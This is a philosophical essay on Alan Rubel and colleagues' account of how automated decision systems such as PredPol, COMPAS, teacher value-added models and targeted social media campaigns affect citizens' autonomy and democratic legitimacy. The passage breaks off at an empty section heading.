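# Alan Rubel on Democratic Legitimacy and Automated Decision Systems

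## From personal autonomy to legitimate government

Political legitimacy is the justification of political authority, a government's right to make rules and back them with force. In *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham ask how automated decision systems affect it. An automated decision system, or algorithmic system, is software that makes, or helps to make, decisions about people by applying a set procedure to data. The book's cases include software that forecasts where crimes will happen, scores that rate schoolteachers, and the targeting of voters on social media. Rubel, Castro and Pham's central claim is that understanding the moral stakes of such software requires asking how it affects people's autonomy. In the case of government, they argue that citizens have a responsibility to use their autonomy to support or reject what governments do, and that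 some algorithmic systems hinder them.

### What autonomy requires

Autonomy is self-government, the ability to form one's own values and beliefs competently and to act on them with enough independence from others. In *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) explain it through ways people can lose it. An employer makes a worker choose between unpaid overtime and dismissal. The worker does prefer the overtime, but coercion produced that preference. Another employer gets the same hours by lying that the firm will otherwise go under. In a harder case, a boss keeps promoting other people to avoid losing a valued employee's skills, and the employee gradually decides that management jobs were never attractive. Nobody threatened or lied to the employee, but the preference is still a response to being denied promotion.

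The authors take most of their account from two philosophers who disagree. John Christman holds that autonomy requires competence and authenticity. Competent people have values and commitments, can reflect on them critically, and can form and carry out intentions that fit them. A value is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting at length on it and on how they came to hold it. Feeling alienated from a value means finding that it does not fit one's sense of who one is over time.

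Marina Oshana thinks facts about a person's psychology cannot be enough to make that person autonomous. She describes a wife, the "angel of the house", who has thought about her subservience and values it, but has no say in the family's major decisions and none of the education or professional standing that would let her change her situation. Oshana stipulates that the woman's values are her own, but denies that she is autonomous, because she lacks actual power over her life. She does not have what Oshana calls substantive independence, which means enough security, money, sound information and freedom from reprisal that other people cannot simply decide how she lives.

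Rubel and colleagues call their view of autonomy ecumenical. They argue that Christman and Oshana mostly agree about which treatment of people is wrong, even where they disagree about who counts as autonomous, so both kinds of condition matter. On this view, authenticity is neither necessary nor sufficient for autonomy. Alienation on reflection is evidence that something has gone wrong, though other facts can defeat that evidence. But when Rubel and colleagues discuss government, they write as if an agreement must satisfy authenticity conditions to carry any force, which seems too strong on their own account.

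They add the notion of quality of agency, meaning how far a person's beliefs and actions are their own. Emotional, deliberative and social pressures can reduce it, as when someone deliberately provokes a person's anger or a contract is too long for anyone to read. Quality of agency comes in degrees, and a person who has the basic capacity for self-government can still exercise it badly on a particular occasion.

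### Where a right to rule could come from

The sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate when the people under it have faith in it, because it is old, because its rulers have charisma, or because people trust its legality (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). This account leaves out justification. In *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, the chapter that makes their political argument, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) treat it as useful social science that answers a different question. A population's deference to a charismatic leader does not show whether the leader's actions are justifiable.

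Some philosophers base the justification of political power on the will of citizens. John Rawls held that political power is justified when it follows a constitution whose essentials free and equal citizens could all reasonably accept. Philip Pettit requires popular control, meaning that citizens have equal access to influence over the government and that their influence pushes it in a direction they all welcome. Under his test, people who lose out in a decision should be able to put their loss down to tough luck. Rawls and Pettit both treat each person's claims as mattering in their own right, which Rubel and colleagues attribute to the person's autonomous will. Democratic will, as a source of legitimacy, consists of citizens' autonomous agreement, voting or public reasoning.

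Joseph Raz instead bases legitimacy on knowledge. On his "service" conception, an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directives are more likely to do what they already have reason to do than if they relied on their own judgement. David Enoch developed the idea further, and Rubel and colleagues illustrate it with a wildlife tour guide who tells the group to put the cameras away and leave, because only the guide knows how dangerous the animals are. Raz accepts that such an authority can override what a majority wants, and Rubel and colleagues suggest that helmet laws, smoking bans and mask mandates might be justified this way.

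The philosopher Fabienne Peter argued in *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy* (2020) that neither will theories nor knowledge theories are adequate alone. She raises the arbitrariness objection to will theories, which is that citizens can want things that nobody should do to anyone. Prendergast's reply to Peter, *Political Legitimacy as Grounded in the Wills of Citizens* (2023), repeats her example of separating children from their parents at the United States border. If there is sufficient justification for believing this is wrong, it does not become legitimate because some citizens want it. Peter's objection to knowledge theories is epistemic underdetermination, meaning that for most political decisions the evidence does not show which answer is right or who has it.

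Peter also rejects a possible way to avoid both problems, which is to say that a decision is legitimate whenever it is right, whatever anyone believes. She imagines that the British Parliament ends up cancelling Brexit after a series of haphazard votes, and that this is the correct decision although nobody at the time can tell. Legitimacy is supposed to settle what to do, at least for a while, and facts that nobody can know cannot do that. She therefore proposes an access constraint, on which facts about what is right can legitimate a decision only through people's beliefs about them.

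Peter's own view is a hybrid with a fixed order. Where someone has sufficiently justified beliefs about what should be done, those beliefs ground legitimacy. Peter calls this normative authority. Where nobody can establish normative authority, legitimacy depends instead on how well a decision adjudicates between citizens' conflicting but valid claims. In a 2017 interview with Foisneau, published as *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, she explained that the will is a secondary ground because its value lies in responding to an epistemic problem. She also thinks this problem is very common, so the secondary ground often applies.

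### How the authors change Peter's hybrid

Rubel and colleagues keep Peter's two sources of legitimacy but reject the switch from one to the other. They point out that arbitrariness remains a problem when the evidence runs out. If anything, arbitrariness and lack of evidence make each other worse. Rubel and colleagues discuss abortion, as Peter does, and grant for the sake of argument that nobody can establish the right answer. A vote could then settle the law. But "tough luck" may not console the losers, and the result may be a truce between hostile camps, which falls short of an arrangement that each side can support for its own reasons.

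They argue instead that a policy can draw legitimacy from normative authority and democratic will at once, and that the stronger the evidence that the policy is good, the less support it needs from citizens' wills. This is sensible for the many cases where the evidence is decent but incomplete, which Peter's either/or handles awkwardly. It helps little with the abortion example, where there is by assumption no decisive evidence. Legitimacy there still depends almost entirely on citizens' wills, and the losing side has no more consolation than before.

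On Peter's account, as Prendergast describes it, the justified belief that a policy is good grounds its normative authority. The authors also require the policy to be good in fact. A policy that people justifiably but mistakenly believe to be good would therefore have normative authority on Peter's account but not on theirs, under which its legitimacy would have to come from democratic will.

They summarise the result in five steps, which come to this:

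1. A legitimate policy needs normative authority, democratic will, or some of each. Normative authority also sets bounds on what the will can legitimate.
2. Normative authority requires that the policy is in fact good and that it meets the access constraint.
3. The access constraint brings autonomy in on this path, since people have to form their beliefs about the policy in a sound way and with sufficient quality of agency.
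4. Democratic will requires a process of voting or public reason.
5. The people in that process have to take part autonomously, or it confers no legitimacy.

Suppose a city lowers the speed limit to 20 miles an hour on the streets around its schools. The policy has normative authority if slower traffic prevents injuries with tolerable drawbacks, and if residents can see figures from streets where the limit already applies and believe in the policy because of those figures. If the council instead publishes figures from a single month when snow kept most cars at home, the policy may be just as good, but the residents' belief in it no longer rests on evidence that it is good.

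The council could instead hold a referendum. The result carries weight if voters understood the question and voted on values they would still endorse on reflection. It carries less if a haulage firm threatened to dismiss employees who voted yes, which undermines their substantive independence, or if a forged letter from the fire brigade convinced people that engines would arrive late, which undermines their competence. If the figures are fairly good and the referendum is honest but close, the two sources of legitimacy combine, so the council needs a smaller majority than it would without any figures. Some policies would be illegitimate even if a referendum approved them, such as abolishing every traffic rule near the one school that most voters' children do not attend.

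### What citizens owe, and what institutions owe them

Rubel and his co-authors are mainly concerned with legitimation, the process in which citizens use their autonomy to support or reject what a government does. Their "democratic obligation" is citizens' responsibility to use their autonomy to understand what their government does and to support it or decline to. A resident who studies the speed limit and campaigns against it meets this responsibility as fully as one who studies it and campaigns for it.

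Without qualification, this would be absurdly demanding, and Rubel and colleagues limit it in a note. They write that it is neither possible nor desirable for everybody to understand every institution, law and action. Almost everyone has a responsibility toward a few broad matters, which they name as fair representation, enfranchisement and basic human rights. Beyond these, people's responsibilities depend on their communities, experience and expertise. For example, a paediatrician or a parent on the affected street may have a responsibility to think about the speed limit that a childless resident across town does not.

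Rubel and colleagues argue that legitimacy depends on citizens exercising their autonomy, and then state that citizens "in turn" have a responsibility to exercise it, but they say little about why. The second claim does not follow from the first, just as a charity's dependence on donations does not by itself oblige any particular person to give. Other claims in the book could support it. The authors hold that people who can set and follow moral principles have obligations to act responsibly because they have that capacity, and that autonomy at its best fits together with one's responsibilities to a community. A reader who accepts those claims will probably find the political responsibility natural, but the authors do not set out the connection as an argument.

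Rubel and colleagues only partly state a matching duty of institutions not to hinder citizens in legitimation; the rest has to be inferred. In their general account of autonomy, people with the capacity for autonomy have valid claims, and others have corresponding obligations. Respect for autonomy also demands fostering people's competence to form beliefs. Their chapter on legitimacy describes what hindering looks like and treats it as a problem, but it doesn't lay down a duty for police departments, city councils or technology companies to refrain from it. If citizens have a responsibility, however, and institutions owe their autonomy respect, then institutions should presumably not stop them from carrying it out. What Rubel and colleagues call democratic agency, access to the information that citizens need for legitimation, also supports this inference. The inference leaves open how much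 hindrance is wrongful and how much is an acceptable part of governing.

Rubel and his co-authors do not judge any government or policy illegitimate all things considered. They say such verdicts are very hard to reach for a policy embedded in complicated institutions, and would take them away from their subject, autonomy. Legitimacy is also a matter of degree, so a defect can reduce a policy's legitimacy without making the policy illegitimate. They call anything that makes legitimation harder, without proving a policy illegitimate, a "drag on legitimation". A drag on one policy is little evidence about the legitimacy of the agency that runs it, and even less about that of the state. Legitimate authorities can make mistakes and remain legitimate, and a legitimate policy can still be morally unjustified, because legitimacy is a less demanding standard than moral justification.

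### Evidence against will, and whose beliefs count

The authors say that stronger evidence can make up for weaker support, but not how much evidence is needed. Their principle can rank two policies that have equal support but different evidence, or equal evidence but different support. It cannot rank a well-evidenced policy that narrowly won a vote against a popular one with little evidence, and these are the cases in which people disagree about experts and majorities. The authors also don't say who judges how strong the evidence is, which is often what is in dispute.

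The difficulty is greater in Peter's later work. Peter (2023), in *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, a book with the same title as her article, still defends a hybrid. Hollebrandse (2025), in *Democracy, Legitimacy and Expertise*, a Leiden master's thesis about the book, reports that what Peter now calls cognitive political authority keeps strict priority over the will. This authority exists only if there is a robust body of evidence on the question, others can identify who has the authority, and that person is competent. Peter expects ordinary politics to meet these conditions rarely. She also criticises hybrids with no order of priority as unstable, because they provide no way to decide which ground should prevail when their grounds conflict.

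That criticism applies only partly to Rubel and colleagues. They let normative authority set the outer bounds of what a vote can legitimate, which is a kind of priority rule, but they offer no such rule within those bounds. The gap would be serious in a theory meant to deliver verdicts, which they have said they will not do. One can show that a piece of software makes it harder for citizens to judge evidence or vote autonomously without knowing how to weigh normative authority against the vote. One would need to know that to say how much the hindrance matters to the policy's legitimacy.

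The other weakness is more serious because it concerns who has to believe that a policy is good. Rubel and colleagues first apply the access constraint to people in general, who need enough information and understanding to assess the policy and believe in it on its merits. When they discuss PredPol, a crime-forecasting program, they say instead that the people implementing the policy need sound reasons. Peter's original constraint is weaker than either version. In a passage that Prendergast quotes, she allows that it can be enough if a single citizen has access to what makes a decision legitimate.

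In the city with the new speed limit, whether the requirement is met depends on how it is worded. Suppose the council acts on one traffic engineer's excellent unpublished study, which residents know nothing about. Peter's minimum is met if the engineer is a citizen, and the officials' version is met if the councillors have understood the study. Only the version about people in general is not met. The authors need that version because they object that some algorithmic systems prevent citizens from assessing policy. If well-informed officials were enough, software that no one in the public could understand would create no problem on this path as long as the officials understood it.

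The most charitable repair is probably to require both that officials act on evidence that supports what they are actually doing, and that the citizens who bear responsibility, given their communities and expertise, can get that evidence and judge it. This fits the authors' note about who has to understand what. It also explains why officials' reasons matter to the authors, because when officials use a tool for something its evidence does not cover, citizens who examine that evidence are looking at the wrong evidence. But this requirement is much stronger than Peter's access constraint, so the authors have to base it on their own claim that citizens have a responsibility to legitimate, not on her argument that legitimacy has to settle what to do.

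## Predictive policing, sentencing scores and teacher ratings

Rubel and his coauthors use PredPol as their main example of software that makes it harder for citizens to judge a policy on its merits. Jeff Brantingham, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, launched it in 2011, and within a decade dozens of American cities were using it. PredPol forecasts where crimes will happen, not who will commit them. It marks these places on a city map with red boxes, each about 500 by 500 feet, for officers to patrol to deter crime.

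Rubel and colleagues ask whether using PredPol has normative authority, and they break this into four questions:

1. Is the policy a good one?
2. Is there ample evidence that it is good?
3. Does that evidence drive people's beliefs about the policy?
4. Do those beliefs match how officials actually carry the policy out?

### How the boxes get onto the map

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the forecasting model, which they adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks. They divide a police division into squares 150 metres on a side and estimate the rate of crime in each square n at time t:

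λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The background rate μₙ is high in squares that had a lot of crime over the past year. The sum runs over the earlier crimes in the square, which happened at times tᵢ. Each triggers θ further crimes on average, and ω sets how fast that effect fades. If a square has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary there adds 0.02 to the rate, which triples it. After a week, about half of that increase is left. The software re-estimates these numbers every morning and maps the 20 squares with the highest rates for the next shift.

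The only inputs are the type, time and place of reported crimes. The output is a ranking of squares, with no advice about what an officer should do there.

### Does it reduce crime?

The evidence Rubel and colleagues cite in PredPol's favour comes from Santa Cruz, California, where police piloted it in July 2011. Burglaries were 27 percent lower than in July 2010. But they argue that cities are complicated and that a single drop in one category of crime cannot show what caused it. The comparison also has no control group, and monthly burglary counts can vary a good deal by chance.

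Atlanta's figures are somewhat better. According to R Street, an American think tank, crime fell by 8 and 9 percent in the two zones where the police piloted PredPol in 2013, and rose in the zones without it. But this was still a before-and-after comparison, and the pilot zones may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the software.

Rubel and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, as evidence against PredPol. RAND, an American research institute, evaluated the experiment in 2014. They say correctly that a system like PredPol had no statistically significant effect on crime overall, but the experiment compared patrols guided by forecasts with patrols guided by ordinary crime maps. The Shreveport police built their own statistical model to estimate the chance of a property crime in each 400-foot square over the next month. Three districts sent overtime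 patrols to the squares with the highest forecasts, while three matched districts sent them to places where property crimes had recently clustered. The null result therefore does not show that patrolling the forecast squares was useless.

It is also weak evidence for a null effect, because with six districts and low, erratic crime counts, the trial had little power to detect a real difference. The monthly meetings that were supposed to settle a common strategy never took place, and monthly officer hours fell by more than 60 percent over the trial. In the first four months, two of the forecast districts, both under one commander, had a statistically significant 35 percent drop in property crime relative to their controls. The third showed no significant change. The early drop did not last, and RAND could not tell whether the commander's strategy, the larger effort or something else explained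 it.

Rubel and colleagues do not discuss the study most favourable to PredPol, which Mohler and colleagues ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day a crime analyst and the algorithm separately chose boxes, and a random draw then decided which set the officers received. The officers did not know there were two sources. The trial covered 510 division-days. The researchers also compared forecasts that no officer saw, in Los Angeles and in Kent in England:

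| Division | Crimes inside the algorithm's boxes | Crimes inside the analyst's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% |

The algorithm was clearly the better forecaster, although more than nine in ten crimes happened outside its boxes. Many misses were to be expected, since the boxes covered only about 1.3 percent of the land in Southwest and about a tenth of a percent in Kent.

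The evidence for preventing crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues estimated that every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the algorithm's boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. At typical patrol levels, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have about 58, or 7.4 percent. But the study randomized whose boxes officers got, not how long they spent in them. Officers went to the boxes when they had spare time, and they had more of it on days with little crime, so part of the association could exist because low crime allowed more patrol.

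The estimate for the analysts' boxes was about half as large and not statistically significant. However, the gap between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error, so the trial does not establish that the algorithm's patrols prevented more crime than the analysts' did. In the Foothill division, where each method was used on 62 days, the raw counts were nearly equal, with 346 of the targeted crimes on the algorithm's days and 347 on the analyst's, but an effect of the claimed size would be hard to detect in numbers this small.

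All seven researchers had some kind of stake. The paper discloses that two of them, including Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol and three others sat on its board of advisors. The remaining two worked for the police forces in the trial. R Street says the financial ties temper the result, which seems fair, though the crime estimate would have the same flaws whoever had run the trial.

Rubel and colleagues conclude that there is not ample evidence that using PredPol is good policy. The Los Angeles trial adds good evidence that the model finds places where burglary and car crime are relatively likely, but much less evidence that acting on the forecasts helps, so it does not overturn their conclusion.

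### What officers did with the boxes

The authors think PredPol raises a further problem, whether or not the evidence for it is strong, because that evidence doesn't match several of the ways the software is actually used.

Some officers patrolled only inside the forecast boxes. The San Francisco police department's chief information officer had heard that Los Angeles needed a slogan, "Think outside the box", to get its officers to patrol elsewhere. Officers in the boxes also questioned people, ran their records and looked for unreported drug use, which Rubel and colleagues say slowed responses to emergencies. Los Angeles also sent helicopters, but crimes are hard to spot from the air, and a criminologist who studies police helicopters expects them to deter people only while they are overhead. Their flight paths also covered a much larger area than the 500-foot box that was supposed to make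 the forecast precise.

The stakes are highest when police use the forecasts to stop individuals. Under American law, being in a high-crime area can help justify a police stop but is not enough on its own. A box on a map could therefore make a stop easier to defend in court, although the forecast contains no information about the person stopped. The authors add that the underlying crime data skew the boxes towards neighbourhoods where most residents belong to racial and ethnic minorities.

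RAND's account of Shreveport has a clear example of this drift, although the software there was not PredPol. The model forecast property crime, but in two districts officers used the forecasts to choose where to stop people for minor violations, such as walking in the road where there was a pavement, and then ran their names through police databases. In the third district they stopped truants and asked about the drug trade. The officers believed that truancy and drugs led to burglary. They may have been right, but the forecasting model was not a test of that belief.

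The authors' argument can be set out in steps:

1. There is some evidence that PredPol helps against some kinds of property crime.
2. On the basis of that evidence, people believe that using PredPol is good policy.
3. The police use it for other things, such as intensive patrols of small areas, helicopter flights and stops of individuals.
4. The evidence about property crime does not show that these other uses are good.
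5. In practice, the evidence about property crime stands in for the missing evidence about the other uses.
6. Citizens therefore find it harder to form justified beliefs about the policy that the police are really carrying out.

The argument depends on the fifth step. If a policy merely had thin evidence behind it, citizens could notice that and object, but the fifth step adds that the existing evidence makes the question look settled, so nobody asks for the evidence that is missing.

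This step is plausible, but the authors support it less well than the others. They show that the uses went beyond the evidence, but not that residents, councillors or police chiefs took the burglary figures as a reason for the helicopters. They assume for the sake of argument that people base their beliefs on the evidence, and infer the rest. A survey of residents, or the minutes of council meetings where PredPol came up, would help to test this.

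They also overstate the conclusion when they write that PredPol "precludes" citizens from legitimating predictive policing. They assessed the policy themselves, largely from newspaper reports and published research, so it is possible to do so. But reporters and academics had to gather and explain the information, and most residents will not do that, so the authors' milder phrase, a drag on legitimation, fits better.

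The evidence from the Los Angeles trial also covers some of the ways police use predictions. Mohler and colleagues told officers to "get in the box" and left the tactics to them, so any effect on crime they measured includes the effects of questioning and stops, but not of helicopters. The trial also didn't measure the harm to the people stopped, which a resident would need to know to decide whether the policy is good overall.

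All of this can happen without algorithms. A police chief could cite an old study of foot patrols to justify using helicopters. Software probably makes the substitution easier, because police can use one map for any number of tactics and it looks equally precise each time.

### Loomis and a score meant for something else

Rubel and colleagues find the same mismatch in a criminal sentence. In February 2013 someone in a stolen car fired a shotgun into a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. The state charged Eric Loomis with five crimes. He denied involvement in the shooting and said he got into the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two less severe charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the court could still treat the dismissed charges as true when deciding the sentence.

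The judge ordered a background report that included scores from COMPAS, a proprietary program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses information such as prior arrests, employment, housing and substance abuse to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss court or offend again. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales. According to the report, the scores were for identifying people who could benefit from supervision or treatment, and courts should not use them to decide the severity of a sentence. The prosecution relied on them anyway, and the judge referred to them when imposing two consecutive terms. Given Loomis's record and the dismissed charges, the sentence might have been the same without the scores.

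Rubel and his co-authors accept that assessing people to match them with drug treatment, job programmes or supervision is reasonable. Evidence that COMPAS estimates risk accurately supports using it for this purpose but not for setting a sentence, because a sentence also depends on what the person did and deserves. They conclude that COMPAS, like PredPol, creates a drag on legitimation.

The parallel is imperfect because the judge's papers included the warning about COMPAS, so the judge did not have to guess at the limits of the evidence. But Wisconsin voters may not have known about the warning, and the authors' argument depends on whether they did.

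Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, would object that this focus on evidence misses the central issue. They argue that legitimacy concerns who is entitled to hold power, which is a separate question from how accurately or efficiently they use it. On their account, COMPAS gave Northpointe an influence over people's liberty that the state used to hold, and this new relationship needs its own justification however well the scores perform.

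The four questions do not obviously cover this worry. A sentencing score that was thoroughly tested and used exactly as its makers intended could pass all four, even if a private firm decided which facts about a defendant count. Rubel and colleagues could answer that citizens may vote on whether to give a firm that role. This seems right, but it makes the issue one of democratic will rather than normative authority, and their discussion of COMPAS covers only normative authority.

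### Wagner, Houston and the secrecy of teacher ratings

The remaining two cases concern value-added models, which estimate how much each teacher contributed to pupils' standardised test results. The software company SAS supplied the models in both cases.

From 2010 Tennessee required schools to evaluate teachers with such a model, and the state legislature endorsed one called TVAAS. About half of the teachers taught untested subjects, and the state rated them partly on a composite score for their whole school. Teresa Wagner taught physical education and Jennifer Braeuner taught art. Observers rated their lessons as excellent every year, but in 2013–14 their schools' composite scores fell from the best possible to the worst. Wagner lost a performance bonus, and Braeuner could no longer be considered for tenure. A federal court upheld the scheme under its most lenient standard, which requires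 only a rational connection to a legitimate government purpose.

The Houston school district adopted a similar SAS model, EVAAS, in 2012, and aimed to remove 85 percent of the teachers rated ineffective. It removed between 20 and 25 percent of them in the first three years, and the court found that the scores were the only basis for the removals. SAS kept the model's workings secret, so teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district also refused to correct known mistakes, saying that changing one teacher's data would mean paying for the whole analysis again and might change every other teacher's score. The court sided with the teachers on whether they had a fair procedure.

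Rubel and colleagues argue that evaluating teachers is a reasonable goal, but that both systems are so flawed that using them cannot have normative authority. They see no similar obstacle to legitimation through democratic will, and say that the models "do not obviously hinder" citizens in their responsibility to legitimate policy. On their account, citizens are still free to recognize that the policy is bad and reject it.

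This is convincing in the Tennessee case. Anyone can understand that the state rated a gym teacher on algebra lessons that other people taught, and voters can object to that without access to the software.

The argument is less convincing for Houston. A voter deciding whether EVAAS is a good way to choose whom to dismiss would want to know how often it rates a teacher wrongly. That is very hard for anyone outside SAS to establish if teachers cannot check their scores and each score depends on all the others. The argument still has some force, since the lawsuit concerned what the district owed to individual teachers, and a voter does not need to recalculate anyone's score to form a view. The district had even published its refusal to correct errors, and a voter could oppose the scheme on that ground alone.

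By the standard the authors apply to PredPol, this secrecy is surely a hindrance. They object to PredPol because it undercuts citizens' ability to assess the reasons for a policy, and secrecy does that more directly than a misleading burglary statistic. They also hold that people's responsibilities depend on their expertise, and in Houston the teachers, who were the citizens best placed to assess a teacher rating, could not check even their own. The authors' "obviously" leaves them some room, but by their own principles Houston should probably count as hindering legitimation and Wagner should not.

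### Is opacity the real threat?

If secrecy is what makes Houston troubling, the trouble might lie in secrecy and complexity generally, and not in any mismatch between evidence and use. The philosopher John Danaher defends a view like this. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. Danaher separates worries about the covert collection of personal data, which are about privacy, from worries about opacity, meaning that people cannot understand the basis on which a system makes decisions. The argument concerns opacity:

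1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Reliance on these systems is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns goods to whatever shelf has space. Workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher thinks that when a government coerces people, they must be able to scrutinise the factors behind a decision as well as know the purpose, though they need not follow every detail.

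Danaher argues that this is difficult to arrange because trade secrecy protects many systems, machine-learning programs often cannot provide reasons for their outputs, and new programs are built on many older ones. He does not conclude that governments should abandon these systems, since they may bring better results and even fairer procedures, which have to be weighed against the loss of understanding.

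Rubel and colleagues explain the trouble with PredPol better than Danaher does. PredPol's published model is fairly easy to understand, since it combines a year of crime reports with a temporary increase after each new crime. Disclosing more about it would not show residents whether helicopters do any good. Danaher's account is the better explanation of the Houston case. The two accounts are compatible, because a citizen judging a policy can lack an understanding of the tool, evidence about its use, or both.

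Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies, and that opacity can undermine legitimacy only by leading to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. The Houston case fits this view well. SAS's secrecy mattered there because it left teachers unable to contest a decision that could end their employment.

Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to those rights and obligations in the relevant sense. If so, standards of legitimacy designed for human rulers apply to them with less force, and anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a new argument. This gives little support to defenders of EVAAS or COMPAS, because a school district dismissed the teachers and a judge sentenced Loomis, and both still had their duties when they consulted software.

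The step would matter more if a system governed with no official responsible for it. Even then, Rubel and colleagues could reply without settling whether an algorithm can have obligations to anyone. They start from citizens' own responsibility to understand and judge what their government does, and an opaque system could still prevent citizens from fulfilling that responsibility.

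## Political targeting and fake groups on social media

The policing, sentencing and teaching cases concern citizens' ability to judge whether a policy is good. Rubel and colleagues use social media to discuss the other source of legitimacy, democratic will, which depends on citizens voting and debating autonomously. Their examples are two organisations that tried to influence voters around 2016.

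Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy in London that built psychological profiles of voters. It worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University psychologist who had a personality app on Facebook. About 270,000 people downloaded the app, but it also collected data on their friends, perhaps 87 million people in all. The firm used the data to target advertisements for Ted Cruz, then seeking the Republican presidential nomination, and later for Donald Trump. Christopher Wylie, a former employee, has described a project to make African Americans less motivated to vote.

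Staff of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with state support, posed as Americans and ran fake groups across the political spectrum, including Stop All Immigrants, Tea Party News, Blacktivist and LGBT United. Real people joined, and some attended rallies that the agency organised. A Senate committee found that race was the agency's preferred subject.

Nobody has established a link between the two organisations. Wylie reports that Cambridge Analytica had contacts with Russian actors, and its parent company says its work in Russia was for private clients. The argument doesn't depend on a link, because it concerns a combination of intrusive data collection, targeted messages and algorithms that promote content, which either organisation could exploit on its own.

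### Four drags on the democratic will

Rubel and colleagues describe four ways in which such campaigns hinder legitimation. One concerns authenticity. People joined Blacktivist because they cared about a real issue, but would probably disown their support if they learned that Russian agents ran the group. This argument is convincing about support for the group but less so about the opinions behind it. Someone who marched with Blacktivist against police shootings could be appalled to learn who organised the march and still oppose police shootings for the same reasons.

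Targeting also provokes strong emotions, such as anger at opponents, to keep people scrolling, and this lowers the quality of their agency. Honest campaigns make people angry too, so the difference must be one of degree, and the authors do not say how much is too much.

Falsehood is the simplest of the four. The fake accounts misled people about who ran the groups and about public affairs, which damages the competence that autonomy requires.

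The authors hold that people develop and exercise autonomy within communities, and that fake communities displaced real ones. According to Wylie, Cambridge Analytica set up fake groups and held their meetings in small rooms so that the groups would feel large. The campaigns also encouraged existing groups to distrust each other, which makes it harder for citizens to settle disagreements by argument.

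### Why the authors moved from individuals to populations

All four drags work by affecting particular people, and for most people the effects were probably slight. Some 126 million Facebook users may have seen the Russian agency's content, but seeing it did not leave them unable to think for themselves. Pham, Rubel and Castro accept this in a later paper, *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, but argue that the main wrong occurs at the level of the population, through what they call emergent manipulation.

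They start from a definition of group manipulation, which they adapt from the philosopher Michael Klenk. Someone aims to manipulate a group when two things are true:

1. They use some tactic to try to get the group to do something.
2. They disregard whether the tactic reveals any real reasons for the group to do it.

Group manipulation is emergent if it has three further features. It is holistic, meaning it is more than the sum of manipulated individuals. It is multiply realizable, meaning many different combinations of members could respond and produce the same result. It also involves powers and regularities that exist only at the group level, such as the ability to mobilise a movement.

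Pham and colleagues distinguish two forms of manipulation, which can occur together. Stochastic manipulation reaches a great many people, expecting to change what a few of them do, which is enough. It works better if the message appeals to people who already half agree. Suppose a candidate leads by 400 votes, and an opponent's campaign makes 50,000 of the candidate's supporters each one percentage point less likely to vote. The candidate loses about 500 votes and therefore the lead, although the campaign barely affected any individual supporter and nobody could say which 500 stayed home because of it.

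Fragmented manipulation hides the source of a message. People receive the message from someone local they trust, who may not know where it came from. It appears to be part of a genuine movement, but a central organisation with its own agenda produced it.

Like stochastic manipulation, an honest party's leaflets go to everyone, change few votes and please people who already lean that way. The disregard for reasons therefore has to distinguish manipulation from ordinary campaigning, and it does not do so reliably. In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, Christiano objects that a similar definition would count a persuader who gives an excellent argument but would happily have used a bad one. Such a person is manipulative, but it is not clear that they have manipulated anyone. Disregard for reasons would likewise count a party that chooses its slogans purely by how well they test, even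 if the winning slogan were a sound argument.

### The "Do So!" campaign

The main example is the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago. Indo-Caribbean voters there tend to support the United National Congress and Afro-Caribbean voters the People's National Movement, and neither group is a majority. During the campaign, a pensioner named Percy Villafana stood with crossed arms and refused to let the prime minister walk across his property. The gesture spread on Facebook and became the symbol of a protest movement called "Do So!".

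Cambridge Analytica, working for the United National Congress, amplified the movement, partly by paying for political graffiti that seemed to come from young people. In a recorded sales presentation, Alexander Nix, later the firm's chief executive, explained that the aim was to increase apathy among all young voters. The firm expected young Afro-Caribbean people to then abstain, while young Indo-Caribbean people would vote because their parents told them to.

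Nix said that this made a difference of about 40 percent in turnout among 18- to 35-year-olds and swung the election by about 6 percent. These figures are a salesman's claims, and Pham and colleagues note that Nix was known for exaggerating. Nix later denied that the firm had ever suppressed votes and said that the campaign was meant to protest against corruption.

The authors find this defence hard to answer if one looks only at individuals. The movement was real, and a young person disgusted with politics could abstain and stand by that choice years later. They reply that young voters as a group could not have endorsed the result in the same way. The campaign was indifferent to the group's interest in voting and lowered its turnout, so it was manipulative by their definition.

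Young voters in general did not obviously lose, since by Nix's account many young Indo-Caribbean people voted and their side gained. The group with a complaint is young Afro-Caribbean voters, whose influence the firm meant to reduce relative to everyone else's. Describing the group this way strengthens the argument, but it also makes the wrong look like a secret attack on one group's political power, and objecting to that may not require a theory of group autonomy.

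### Collective autonomy and social trust

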